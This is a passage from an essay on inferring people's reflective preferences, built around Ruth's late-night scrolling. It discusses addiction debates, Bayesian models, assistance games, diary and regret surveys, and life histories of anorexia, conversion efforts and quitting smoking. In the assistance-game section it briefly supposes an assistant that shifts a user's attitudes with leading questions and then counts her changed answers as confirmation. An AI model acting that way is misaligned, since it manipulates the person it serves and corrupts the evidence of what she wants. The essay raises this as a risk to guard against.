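Prior knowledge of a person's beliefs and values can resolve much of what behaviour leaves undetermined. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies will think a misreading more likely. De Font-Reaulx also proposes inferring values from other values. Someone who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine would help probably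 values being vaccinated, even if nobody has seen her get a jab. Similarly, if Ruth wants to be alert at work and thinks that sleep makes her alert, she puts some value on sleep. This doesn't show whether she values sleep more than the videos, which is the question her behaviour left open.

Her statements can help show what she wants, but only with some assumption about what leads people to make them. Speaking is itself behaviour, so a complete policy already includes what she says at breakfast, and the theorem applies to her words as much as to her taps. A planner that makes people complain about whatever they love most would fit the same record. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against simply adopting a person's own account of her rationality, since people's answers about their values can change with the order of the questions.

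### Caplan and Alexander on addiction

The economist Bryan Caplan and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander have disagreed for years about what an addict's behaviour shows. They start from much the same facts but, in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, assume different planners.

Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, uses the economist's distinction between preferences and constraints. A person might not buy a Ferrari because he can't afford one or because he would rather have something else. Paralysis is a constraint, because a paralysed person can't walk. Alcoholism, according to Caplan, is only an unusually strong preference for drink. He proposes a "Gun-to-the-Head Test" for unclear cases: if a threat would make the person act differently, then he could have done so all along and preferred not to. Most addicts respond to much weaker incentives. Caplan cites studies finding that hard drug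 users cut their consumption quite a lot when prices rise, and that many heavy users of drugs or alcohol will stop for a moderate payment.

Many alcoholics say they regret drinking, but Caplan gave this little weight, because expressing regret is "an excellent way to deflect social and legal sanctions". Alexander's 2015 reply, *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, describes a man who drinks for years, then joins Alcoholics Anonymous and goes to meetings three times a week for three years. After one terrible day he gets drunk. He is so ashamed that he attempts suicide, and when he recovers he goes back to the meetings. It would be extraordinary for him to do all this just to maintain a cover story. Alexander argues that with this much suspicion one could prove almost anything, such as that Caplan is secretly a Republican who writes libertarian books as a disguise. This is an informal version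 of Armstrong and Mindermann's first result, that an observer who may assume anything about how goals produce behaviour can attribute any goal to a person.

Caplan answered in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* that "I have a disease" is such a convenient excuse that heavy drinkers don't experience it as deception. He also pointed out that people often feel remorse, or wish for different preferences, without being ill. In a 2019 post on Econlib, he had already granted that many alcoholics would probably press a button that removed their craving. He called this a meta-preference and insisted that, given the cravings they have, they prefer to drink. In the defence about sanctions, he doubted that the alcoholic's regret is sincere. Here he accepted that the alcoholic wishes to be rid of the craving, but denied that this wish changes what he prefers.

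Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, thinks meta-preferences are a useful idea but objects to calling both conflicting wants "preferences". He calls the wants a person endorses "goals" and the ones she would rather not have "urges". In his simplified model, the brain compares the competing wants and acts on the strongest. Alexander imagines a man whose goal of staying sober for his family has strength 100 and whose urge to drink has strength 200, so he drinks. A drug reduces the urge to 180, and joining Alcoholics Anonymous raises the goal to 120. Therapy and a threat from his boss raise the goal to 150, but he still drinks. Then he stakes $20,000 on staying sober and reads a book about self-control, which raises the goal to 190, and he stops. Months later, a friend dies and he gives up the meetings. The urge is now 200 and the goal 170, and he starts drinking again.

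The man wants to look after his family throughout, but an observer who inferred his preferences from his conduct would conclude that he preferred drink, then sobriety, then drink again. A gun works like the $20,000, by adding an enormous incentive on one side. It shows that he can stop when someone threatens to shoot him, but not which of his wants he would side with if nobody did.

The test also counts too many things as preferences. Someone with a migraine would go to a loud party if threatened with a gun, so by this standard a migraine is just a preference for dark rooms. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander adds that there is no sharp line between preferences and constraints. A person holding her breath feels at every moment that she could manage one more second, but most people cannot last three minutes whatever the reward.

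Caplan's model may still be good enough for predicting the effect of a tax on alcohol. Both models predict that drinkers will respond to incentives, so the price studies don't support one over the other. Whether a drinker would press the button is more important evidence of what he would want on reflection, and Caplan and Alexander agree that many would press it.

A button press still needs interpreting. Caplan guesses that most gay people in the intolerant world of 1960 would have pressed a button to become straight. Many of them would have done so because others treated them badly, so the press would have been weak evidence of what they would want in a kinder place. Alexander admits a similar difficulty with urges. A person of normal weight who wants to look like a supermodel doesn't endorse her hunger, even though the hunger isn't the problem.

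### Adding a statement to the evidence

Bayes' theorem shows where each of these disagreements enters. Let $\theta$ be what Ruth would prefer on reflection, $b$ the record of her behaviour and $m$ her statement that she wishes she didn't want the videos. Then

$$P(\theta \mid b, m) \propto P(\theta)\,P(b \mid \theta)\,P(m \mid \theta, b).$$

The first factor on the right is how likely each value of $\theta$ seemed beforehand. The second, $P(b \mid \theta)$, is how often a person with given reflective preferences would behave like this. It replaces the planner and amounts to a model of temptation. The third is a model of how statements arise. Caplan suggests that regret deflects blame. If he is right, people who would happily go on drinking express regret about as often as people who would rather stop, so hearing it should not change our estimate of $\theta$. That is hard to believe in Alexander's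 example.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses. Under $H_1$ Ruth would prefer sleep on reflection, and under $H_2$ she would prefer scrolling. The two are equally likely at the start, and she scrolls on 24 of 30 nights. Suppose also that a person who reflectively prefers sleep gives in to temptation and scrolls with probability 0.6 each night, and that a person who reflectively prefers scrolling does so with probability 0.8, because she sometimes falls asleep first. If the nights are independent, the odds of $H_1$ against $H_2$ are

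$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.8}\right)^{24}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.2}\right)^{6} \approx 0.064,$$

which gives $H_1$ a probability of about 6 percent. A person of the first kind would scroll on 18 nights out of 30 on average, so 24 is a lot for her.

If people who reflectively prefer sleep are twice as likely as others to say what Ruth said, her statement doubles the odds to about 0.128 and raises the probability of $H_1$ to 11 percent. An assistant that reasoned this way would give her statement reasonable weight and still go on loading the videos.

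The calculation assumes that everyone who would prefer sleep has the same difficulty resisting, and that each night is a fresh toss of the same coin. Suppose instead that these people come in two equally common types. Some resist fairly well and scroll with probability 0.4 every night, while others hardly resist at all and scroll with probability 0.8. The average is still 0.6, so the two models make the same prediction about any single night. They disagree about a month. The odds are now

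$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.8}\right)^{24}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.2}\right)^{6} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.8}{0.8}\right)^{24}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.2}\right)^{6} \approx 0.5.$$

The first term is almost zero, because someone who resisted fairly well would be very unlikely to scroll on 24 nights out of 30. The second term is exactly one half. So $H_1$ has a probability of about 33 percent based on behaviour alone. Ruth's statement doubles the odds, which raises the probability to 50 percent.

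| Chance of scrolling if she reflectively prefers sleep | 30 nights | 30 nights and the statement | 60 nights at the same rate and the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 every night | 6% | 11% | Under 1% |
| Either 0.4 or 0.8 on all nights | 33% | 50% | 50% |

Her statement doubled the odds in both models, but changing the model of temptation multiplied them by almost eight. The conclusion depends more on how people who would rather sleep are assumed to behave with a phone in their hands than on her statement. Whoever builds the assistant can't check that assumption against the log, though they may think of the log as hard data and the statement as the subjective part of the evidence.

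In the first model, another month of Ruth scrolling at the same rate nearly rules out $H_1$, even with her statement. In the second model, the extra month has practically no effect. People who prefer scrolling scroll exactly as often as people who would prefer sleep but hardly resist, so more nights of data can't distinguish the two groups.

Other behaviour might indicate that someone would rather not want to use their phone, such as leaving it in the kitchen or going to bed early to avoid it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, unlike the willing one, also struggled against his desire for the drug. But an observer would again have to assume something about how often people with and without that second-order desire do these things.

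The assistant also needs to take some care in modelling how statements arise. In the second model, the record has already ruled out people who are fairly good at resisting, so the assistant should ask how often people who would prefer sleep *and scroll most nights* say what Ruth said. Suppose that 40 percent of contented scrollers make such a statement. If 90 percent of heavy scrollers who would prefer sleep make it, because they have more to complain of, $H_1$ rises to 53 percent. If only 60 percent do, because many have given up hope of changing, $H_1$ rises to 43 percent. Surveys and diaries can put some limits on these figures.

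Repetition can mislead an assistant as well. If Ruth complained at thirty breakfasts and the assistant treated each complaint as independent evidence that doubled the odds, the odds would rise about a billionfold. But one lasting cause, such as a habit of apologising for herself, could produce all thirty complaints. The first model has the same flaw in how it treats her scrolling.

### An assistance game in which the person doesn't know her own preferences

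In a standard assistance game, the human knows the reward parameter $\theta$ and the assistant does not, so a statement is another move she can use to tell the assistant about it. If she can speak clearly enough, the assistant can ask her what she wants.

If $\theta$ stands for reflective preferences that Ruth hasn't worked out, a more suitable model would put her present attitudes, $z$, between $\theta$ and what she does. These attitudes include the craving, her wish to be rid of it and her opinion of herself at breakfast. She knows something about $z$, and her actions and statements depend on it. But $z$ depends only partly on $\theta$, because it also depends on tiredness, upbringing and what she last read about screens.

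In this game even a perfectly honest and articulate Ruth can tell the assistant only about $z$. Asking her again, or more precisely, may clear up misunderstandings about her attitudes, but it can't reveal more about $\theta$ than those attitudes contain. To find out more, the assistant has to help Ruth learn. It could suggest two weeks without the videos, or tell her that the newspaper scare was false and see whether she still has the wish. A player who already knew $\theta$ would gain nothing from such experiments.

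The same freedom creates a risk that the standard game doesn't have. By asking leading questions, an assistant could change $z$ without bringing it closer to what Ruth would think after careful reflection, and then treat her new answers as confirmation. So the model has to separate influences that make her attitudes better informed from those that merely alter them. Her preference-change preferences are relevant because they concern which influences she would accept.

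In the standard game, a single move can tell the assistant a lot because both players are pursuing the same reward. But when Ruth taps on another video at one in the morning, she may not be pursuing $\theta$. If she tells the assistant at that hour to forget what she said at breakfast, it can't assume that the latest instruction is the best evidence. It needs a model of how her statements at each hour depend on her reflective preferences. Even then, it would need a rule for acting when her attitudes truly conflict.

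### Axioms for preferences over preferences

Some economists have looked for second-order preferences in richer kinds of choice data, because the usual kind is limited. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (2026) models a person with two rankings of the same options, called Now and Hereafter. Ruth's Now ranking might put videos first and her Hereafter ranking sleep. Suppose her choices are path independent, meaning that she ends up with the same option however she splits the set into groups, chooses from each group and then chooses among the winners. By a classic theorem, such choices reveal exactly one strict ranking, but they can't show by themselves that it is a compromise between two others. The model therefore adds an axiom about how choices change between modes of deliberation.

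*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) opens with a husband asking his wife why she didn't just tell him to wash the dishes. She answers that he should want to wash them. Ji models an evaluator who, like the wife, cares about both the outcome of a choice and what it reveals about the chooser, who prefers the chosen option to every other one available. The evaluator and the chooser can be the same person. Ji's axioms yield a unique representation that separates the evaluator's preference for outcomes from her second-order preference.

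An earlier version, Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, gives the value of choosing $x$ from a menu $A$ as

$$U(x, A) = u(x) + v(x) - v(r(A)).$$

Here $u$ measures the value of the outcome, and $v$ represents the ranking the evaluator thinks the chooser ideally ought to have. $r(A)$ is a reference option against which she judges choices from the menu $A$. She needs one because the same choice can be creditable or shameful depending on the alternatives. In Ji's example, an investor wants a partner who cares about money. One candidate took \$10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took \$20 when he could have had \$30. The first is the better prospect, even though he ended up with less, because he took the larger amount available to him.

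Suppose Ruth's outcome values are 6 for the videos and 3 for sleep, while her ideal ranking gives the videos 0 and sleep 2. If she measures herself against the available option she ranks highest in her ideal ranking, scrolling when she could sleep is worth $6 + 0 - 2 = 4$ and sleeping is worth $3 + 2 - 2 = 3$, so she scrolls. An observer who sees only this choice can't tell that she has a second-order preference. But on a night flight where she can't sleep, the same videos are worth the full 6, without the loss of 2 from guilt, because choosing the only available option reveals nothing about her.

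If Ruth measures herself against the worse option instead, scrolling brings no guilt, but choosing sleep is worth 5, compared with 3 if the phone's battery dies and she has no choice. The difference of 2 is now pride. In general, with $w$ for the videos, $s$ for sleep and $A$ for the menu containing both,

$$[U(w,\{w\}) - U(w,A)] + [U(s,A) - U(s,\{s\})] = v(s) - v(w).$$

The reference option cancels out. Guilt and pride together give the strength of her second-order preference, whichever standard she uses.

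To use this, an observer has to know how Ruth ranks the same outcome with and without alternatives, which ordinary choices from a menu don't reveal. Ji considers three ways to get this data. People could choose their menus in advance, but choosing a menu may itself make them feel proud or guilty. Researchers could combine choices with people's reports of their feelings, but they would then have to model those statements too. The third and most direct method is a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has to accept the division. Before playing, the second player sees how several candidates divided money in the past and what options each had, then picks one as the dictator. Because he wants money, he has a reason to rank the candidates' preferences. This could test all Ji's axioms, but it would measure his preferences about other people's preferences rather than about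 his own, so the equivalent for Ruth would show what kind of housemate she wants.

Ji's definition is also narrower than the usual idea of a second-order desire. In the 2025 paper, preferring a preference means preferring to behave as if one had it. Ji sets aside a wife's complaint that her husband does the dishes willingly but dislikes doing them, because the complaint is about his desires and not his choice. The model covers Ruth's wish to choose sleep over the videos, which is close to what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, but not her wish to stop craving the videos.

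The ideal ranking also doesn't have to be wise. Ji mentions the philosopher Alfred Mele's story of Bruce, who agrees to take part in a crime but loses his nerve and leaves before it begins. Bruce may regard this as a failure of self-control. Perfect data about his choices and feelings could reveal that he ideally prefers to go through with the crime, but we still wouldn't know whether he would prefer that after thinking it over.

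## Surveys, diaries and life histories

The calculations about Ruth used invented figures for how often people give in to temptation and how often they complain about it. Researchers have collected real figures by asking people about their desires during an ordinary week, and by asking smokers and phone users what they regret. These surveys and diaries show how common mixed feelings are. To learn what becomes of those feelings, we need life histories, in which people look back years later on a desire they once approved or disapproved of.

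### Diaries of everyday temptation

For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave pocket computers to 205 people in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students. The devices signalled seven times a day for a week. At each signal, participants reported any desire they felt or had felt in the past half hour, how strong it was, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it, even slightly. They then rated how much it conflicted with their personal goals.

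Participants reported 7,827 desires, of which 53 percent involved no conflict and 9 percent involved high conflict. They tried to resist 42 percent of their desires. They acted on about 17 percent of the desires they resisted and 70 percent of those they didn't. So most desires in this sample were unlike Ruth's craving, and most resistance worked, at least up to the moment of the report.

The strength of a desire was unrelated to how much it conflicted with the person's goals. So even if we could tell from Ruth's phone log exactly how badly she wants the videos, we couldn't tell from it whether wanting them troubles her.

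In *Self-control failures, as judged by themselves*, Lades and Delaney (2024) used a cheaper method. They asked 248 people at a university to divide the previous day into episodes and answer similar questions about each. They defined a self-control failure as a desire that someone tried to resist but satisfied anyway, which leaves the judgement to the participants. Participants reported 531 failures among 3,676 desires, or 14 percent. They gave in to about a third of the desires they resisted, nearly double the rate in Würzburg. Timing may explain part of the difference, because someone signalled during the day can still be resisting a biscuit she will eat ten minutes later, whereas someone describing yesterday knows whether she gave in.

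Media use was especially hard to resist. Participants tried to resist 144 of their 348 desires to use media, and gave in to 110 of those. They tried to resist a larger share of their desires to sleep, 438 of 587, but gave in to only 61 of those. A companion analysis by Hofmann's group, reported in the University of Chicago's *Study finds lure of entertainment, work hard for people to resist*, found that sleep and leisure were the most conflicted desires because they competed with work and other obligations. An assistant that assumed people always prefer sleep to their other desires would therefore often be wrong about what they want.

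Lades and Delaney also measured mood. On a scale from 0 to 6, positive feeling averaged 4.35 in episodes without a self-control failure, 3.90 in episodes with one and 3.54 in episodes with more, after adjustment for the number of desires people had and satisfied. Giving in may make people worse off even at the time or, as Lades and Delaney point out, a low mood may cause the failure. If the failure does lower mood, the cause may be people's disapproval of the indulgence rather than the indulgence itself. In that case Ruth could enjoy her evenings more by giving up either the videos or the guilt, and the mood ratings can't settle which she should give up.

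The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people see themselves as having as many self-control problems as behavioural economists suppose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied with a one-question survey in which 70 percent of 200 people said they had some self-control problem. The diaries suggest that both could be right, since someone can have a real problem with one or two desires and satisfy most of the others without guilt.

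Laboratory tests of impatience cannot replace asking people about their daily lives. Economists measure present bias, a special preference for immediate rewards, by offering choices between sooner and later payments. *Present Bias and Everyday Self-Control Failures* (Delaney and Lades, 2017) found that present bias did not predict everyday self-control.

### Regret about cigarettes, phones and chatbots

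*The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (Fong and colleagues, 2004) reports a telephone survey of more than 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia in late 2002. About 90 percent agreed that, given the choice again, they would never have started smoking, with almost no difference between the countries. Regret was more common among older smokers, women, people who had made more attempts to quit and people who worried about their health.

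Regret about starting to smoke concerns a past decision, so it is not quite a second-order desire. A smoker could regret starting without wanting to stop now, and some apparently do. Cancer Research UK's *Most regret ever starting smoking* (2012) reports that 85 percent of British smokers and ex-smokers regretted starting, while a recent poll in Drink and Drugs News' *More than a million people quit smoking last year* (2026) found only that more than half of smokers would like to stop. The surveys are years apart and cover different groups, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

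Phone users are more evenly divided. *About half of Americans say they spend too much time* (Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 9,750 American adults. Fifty-three percent said they spent too much time on their smartphones, and 36 percent said the amount was about right. Among adults under 30, 70 percent said it was too much, and 62 percent said their phones hurt their sleep. Forty-five percent of all adults had tried to cut back in the past year. A quarter of those who tried said they had been very or extremely successful, and about as many reported little or no success.

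Ruth's complaint is therefore ordinary, but the survey doesn't show how much it reveals about her. Suppose that half of adults would prefer on reflection to use their phones less. The 53 percent who complain could include 80 percent of that half and 26 percent of the other, in which case a complaint would triple the odds that someone would prefer less use. But if 53 percent of each half complained, a complaint would be no evidence at all. Pew measured the average of the two rates. To separate them, someone would have to know what the respondents would think on reflection, which the respondents mostly don't know themselves.

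Chatbot users have similar misgivings. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed 1,163 American users in May 2026. Thirty-nine percent said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51 percent felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts. But only 8 percent said AI had made their critical thinking worse, and 42 percent said AI had improved it. So at least 31 percent of users felt too dependent without reporting any harm to their critical thinking. They may dislike dependence itself, fear later harm, or be repeating a worry they have heard.

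A usage log would not be enough to identify who is dependent on AI. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing measures of AI dependence did not match what participants said about themselves. How often they used a chatbot, and how that changed over time, seemed more informative than session length.

Some teenagers have described their objections in more detail. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) collects posts about Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. One poster, imagining looking back on being 17, wrote, "I don't want all I remember to be obsessing over chats with AI". This is a global preference in Parfit's sense, because it concerns a whole stretch of life. Others used the app less once they had friends to see, a job or a relationship, whether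 or not they had ever wanted to lose the desire to use it. For them the app may have been filling a gap. Adults write similar posts. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), some users describe deliberately stopping after deciding that chatbots were harming them, and some were still distressed afterwards. Contented users have little reason to write such posts, so the posts can show what regret is like but not how common it is.

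The main surveys and diaries measure related but different attitudes.

| Source | What people reported | Result | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | A desire conflicted with their goals | 47% of desires | Whether they wished not to have the desire |
| Lades and Delaney | They resisted a desire and gave in | 14% of desires | Whether they were right to resist |
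| Fong and colleagues | They would not start smoking again | About 90% of smokers | Whether they want to stop now |
| Bishop and colleagues | They spend too much time on their phones | 53% of adults | Whether they would enjoy the alternative more |

### How far to trust the answers

People apply different standards when they judge their own desires. In Würzburg, perfectionists reported more conflict than other people. Hofmann and colleagues also asked 69 outsiders to rate how problematic each type of desire usually is. Women reported more conflict than men, although the outsiders rated the women's desires as less problematic. People with a strong sense of entitlement reported less conflict than others, although the outsiders rated their desires as, if anything, more problematic. A complaint from someone who disapproves of most of what she does therefore deserves less weight than the same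 complaint from someone who rarely finds fault with herself.

A lack of conflict is also ambiguous. Participants with more self-control had fewer conflicted desires but were not noticeably better at resisting desires in the moment, a pattern that *Beyond Resistance* (2026) also emphasises. They may arrange their lives to avoid temptation. If Ruth had started leaving her phone in the kitchen five years ago, she might report no conflict today because she had already satisfied her second-order desire.

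The wording of a question can change the answer a good deal. Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, used a web panel to ask 1,331 American smokers, "If you had it to do over again, would you start smoking cigarettes?", with "yes", "no" and "don't know" as the possible answers. The share who said no was 71.5 percent, almost 20 points below the figure for regret in the telephone survey. About 8 percent said yes, and 21 percent didn't know. The share of smokers who were clearly content was small in both surveys, but the telephone survey's agree-or-disagree format seems to have hidden how many were unsure.

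The surveys also differed in year and in whether an interviewer asked the questions, so wording may not explain the whole gap. In 2008, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau tested the effect of an interviewer by asking University of Maryland graduates about their academic careers and checking the answers against university records. Graduates admitted to unflattering facts, such as poor grades, more readily on the web than to a telephone interviewer. The tendency to give answers that make a good impression is called social desirability bias. Smokers may have felt some pressure to express regret to a stranger on the phone. Such pressure could explain why Fong and colleagues found more regret among smokers who thought smoking was socially unacceptable, but those smokers also had more to regret, because disapproval is itself a drawback of smoking.

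Public opinion can also affect what people say about a habit in general more than what they say about their own. In a Pew survey of 1,391 American teenagers, described in KSL's *Nearly half of teens say social media is bad for youth*, 48 percent said social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14 percent said the same about themselves. Some may have been repeating what adults say about teenagers, and some may have been flattering themselves. Forty-five percent said they spent too much time on social media, so many felt this way without thinking it was mostly bad for them.

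This bias also affects behaviour. In Würzburg, people were more likely to resist a conflicted desire if someone else was there. When her brother walks in, Ruth might put her phone away for the same reason she complains about it at breakfast.

### Failing to do what one wants to do

Many people who say they want to change do not, but this alone doesn't show that they never meant it. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. The typical treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 percent of the comparison group, but changed their behaviour more than about 64 percent of it. *The Intention-Behavior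 Gap* also concludes that changing what people intend doesn't guarantee a change in what they do.

These results are evidence that stated intentions influence behaviour, although the treatments may have affected behaviour in other ways too. An earlier review by Sheeran, from 2002, also supports this. In the studies that allowed a comparison, about 47 percent of people who intended to do something healthy, such as exercising or going for cancer screening, failed to do it. Even so, people with the intention were over seven times as likely to act as people without it, of whom only about 7 percent did.

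The Würzburg diaries suggest why people act on desires they sincerely object to. Participants gave in to about 26 percent of the strongest desires they resisted and 11 percent of the weakest. Drinking made a larger difference. Resistance usually lowered the chance of acting on a desire by about 50 percentage points, but by only 11 when participants were very drunk. They also reported more conflict when very drunk than when sober, which suggests that alcohol weakened their resistance without making their objections insincere.

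Trying to give up smoking also usually ends in failure. According to Drink and Drugs News, 35 percent of British smokers tried to stop in 2025, and 29 percent of those who tried succeeded. That figure overstates lasting success. ASH's *Over a million quit smoking in 2025* explains that the study behind it counted people as successful if they were still not smoking when interviewed, even if they had stopped only the week before. Nayak and colleagues cite a success rate of only 6 percent among Americans who try.

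If someone has never tried to change, that is somewhat better evidence that their wish is weak. In the Pew survey, about 38 percent of the people who said they used their phones too much had not tried to cut back in the past year. Some may have been content with their phone use and merely agreed with a common criticism, while others may have given up after earlier attempts. The survey asked about only one year, so its data can't separate the two groups.

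### Whose values decide which self is real

People who think about a case like Ruth's often say that one of her attitudes is the real her. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe studied how observers make this judgment. Participants in their first study read about people whose behaviour had changed, and were more likely to say the change had brought out the person's true self if they thought the new behaviour was morally good.

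The second study used changes that liberals and conservatives disagree about. Each side tended to see the behaviour it approved of as expressing the true self. A third study varied whether a belief or a feeling drove the behaviour, which mattered much less than whether the observer approved of the result. So observers don't consistently side with considered judgement or with spontaneous feeling. This may partly explain why most readers side with Huck Finn's sympathy and with the unwilling addict's judgement.

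This is a problem for anyone who infers reflective preferences, including a researcher reading interviews or a company training an assistant on human ratings. If the raters think sleep is more respectable than short videos, they will tend to conclude that the real Ruth wants to sleep, and they may think they discovered this in her answers. They could check by imagining the reverse case, in which Ruth spent her nights studying, wished she could relax, and felt better after a month of videos. Someone who trusts her wish in one case and dismisses it in the other needs a reason besides their own preference for studying.

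The same caution applies to life histories. Most readers will approve of the later views of the people in the cases below, which makes it easy to assume that those views were the reflective ones.

### People who disowned the wish to be thin

In the early 2000s, the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan, with Tony Hope and Anne Stewart, interviewed ten young women with anorexia nervosa, aged 13 to 21, about their illness and its treatment. Most understood the medical facts well, including the risk of death, and did well on a standard test of competence to decide about treatment. But some cared more about being thin than about their health or even their lives. Some also said that anorexia had become part of who they were, and they would be reluctant to lose it even if it could vanish by magic. They endorsed their desire to be thin, much as Frankfurt's willing addict endorses his craving.

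Some who had begun to recover said that thinness now mattered less to them. In later interviews with 29 women, published by Hope, Tan and colleagues in 2011, many distinguished without prompting between their real selves and the anorexia. Others were ambivalent or felt the two were hard to separate.

People's endorsement of their own treatment can change quickly. Angela Guarda and colleagues (2007) surveyed 139 patients shortly after they entered hospital with eating disorders, and again two weeks later. At first, 46 of them said that they didn't need to be there. By the second survey, 20 of the 46 had changed their minds and 26 had not. Eating more regularly may have changed their minds, but so may spending two weeks among staff who wanted them to agree.

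The Minnesota starvation experiment of 1944–45 gives an independent reason to distrust judgements that people make while starving. In the experiment, 36 healthy men lived on a severely reduced diet for about six months, and many became depressed, irritable and preoccupied with food. This doesn't explain why someone would value thinness, but it shows that lack of food alone can change what a person thinks and cares about. A patient's dieting may therefore be part of the reason she endorses it.

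Interviews with recovered patients leave out those who never recovered. In a follow-up study by Kamryn Eddy and colleagues (2017), about 31 percent of women with anorexia had recovered after nine years and 63 percent after 22. Someone who interviewed only the women who recovered early would have thought that the wish to be thin fades much sooner than it usually does.

### People who sought to lose same-sex attraction

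Many real people have wanted to be rid of a desire, like the man in the LessWrong discussion who desperately wanted not to desire his neighbour. In 2009, an American Psychological Association task force reviewed the research on attempts to change sexual orientation and concluded that such attempts were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm. People often made these attempts because of religious conviction or because they feared losing their families and communities.

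John Dehlin and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,612 current and former members of the Mormon church who had experienced same-sex attraction. At least 73 percent of the men and 43 percent of the women had tried to change, usually by several methods and over many years. Most reported that their efforts had been ineffective or harmful. Some reported benefits, but these included accepting their attractions, the opposite of their original goal. Annesa Flentje and colleagues (2014) studied 38 people who had gone through therapy to become heterosexual and later returned to a gay or lesbian identity. These people once had second-order desires that were strong and sincere by any ordinary measure.

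Their acceptance may have been sour grapes. People who can't get rid of a desire have a motive to stop minding it, which is different from discovering that nothing was wrong with it. Caplan's imaginary button would remove the difficulty of changing, so the test is whether someone who has come to accept his attraction would still press it. The nearest evidence is indirect. In a 2013 Pew survey of 1,197 LGBT Americans, only 7 percent called their orientation or gender identity a negative factor in their lives, while 34 percent called it positive and 58 percent said it made little difference. Most had probably never tried to change, so the survey doesn't rule out sour grapes among those who did.

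Some people who stopped trying to change their attractions did not come to approve of them. The task force described people who kept their religious beliefs and chose to live by them while recognising that their attractions would remain. It advised therapists to help clients explore the conflict between the two without deciding the outcome in advance.

Two studies from the early 2000s show how much the choice of participants can affect the result. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer (2003) interviewed 200 people who said they had become more heterosexual, and concluded that some had really changed. Many had been referred by religious ministries that promoted such change. Ariel Shidlo and Michael Schroeder (2002) interviewed 202 people who had been through similar programmes, and 87 percent considered the attempt a failure. Shidlo and Schroeder had at first advertised for people whom the therapy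 had harmed. In 2012 Spitzer apologised for his study, saying he had had no way of knowing whether his participants' accounts were accurate.

### Former smokers

Many smokers who wish to be rid of their craving eventually stop, and few seem to regret it. Lion Shahab and Robert West (2009) surveyed 879 English ex-smokers and found that 69 percent said they were happier than when they smoked, while 3 percent said they were less happy.

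But ex-smokers who are miserable without cigarettes are likely to start again, and a survey of ex-smokers will then miss them. Memory can also distort the answers. Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) put students through a study-skills course that did not improve their grades. Afterwards, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course seem effective. Ex-smokers may likewise exaggerate how unhappy smoking made them, especially after the effort of quitting.

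Some studies measure people's feelings before and after they quit smoking, so they don't rely on memory. Gemma Taylor and colleagues (2014) combined 26 such studies and found that anxiety, depression and stress fell among people who quit, compared with people who continued. People whose lives were improving may have found it easier to quit, so quitting may not have caused all of the difference. Still, the ex-smokers' favourable view of quitting doesn't seem to come only from misremembering how they felt before.

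In the survey by Nayak and colleagues, smokers who thought a lot about the health effects of smoking had about eight times the odds of regretting that they had started, after adjustment for demographic differences. Regret may make people think about their health, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. But if most of the regret were an unthinking response to public disapproval, we would expect it to be weaker among the smokers who had thought most.

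### Which second-order attitudes lasted

Strength, persistence, sacrifice and a good grasp of the facts do not separate the smokers' second-order desires from those of the other two groups, though they might seem to show how deep such a desire goes. Many people who tried to lose their same-sex attraction kept at it for years and suffered for it, perhaps more than most smokers do. Patients with anorexia could give reasons for valuing thinness and knew the harm it might do them. Such features show that someone means what she says, but some people in both of these groups later changed their minds.

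A more useful question is what kept the attitude in place. The wish to be free of same-sex attraction often depended on a religious teaching or on other people's hostility, and it could fade when someone left the community or met people who lived happily without the wish. Disapproval adds to smokers' regret too, but they would still have their lungs and their money to worry about if everyone around them approved of cigarettes. For Ruth, the equivalent test is whether she would still mind the late nights if nobody else thought they were bad for her.

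It also helps to know whether the attitude lasts when the person's condition changes. Many anorexia patients changed their view of thinness as they recovered from starvation. Former smokers typically wanted to stop while they still smoked, and they continue to approve of that wish after the craving has weakened or gone, so they have judged the habit both with and without the desire. The people who failed to lose their same-sex attraction could not make this comparison, so their giving up the wish is weaker evidence of what they would have thought if they had succeeded.

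These signs come from three groups whose outcomes researchers already knew, and nobody seems to have tested whether the signs predict which second-order desires will last. A prospective test would record people's attitudes and their reasons at the start, then follow everyone, including those who relapse or drop out. Ruth could try a small version herself by going without the videos for two weeks. She would need to write down how she felt before, during and after, because her memory of those evenings might change to suit whatever she decided.

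## Laboratory tests of the rules people want their choices to follow

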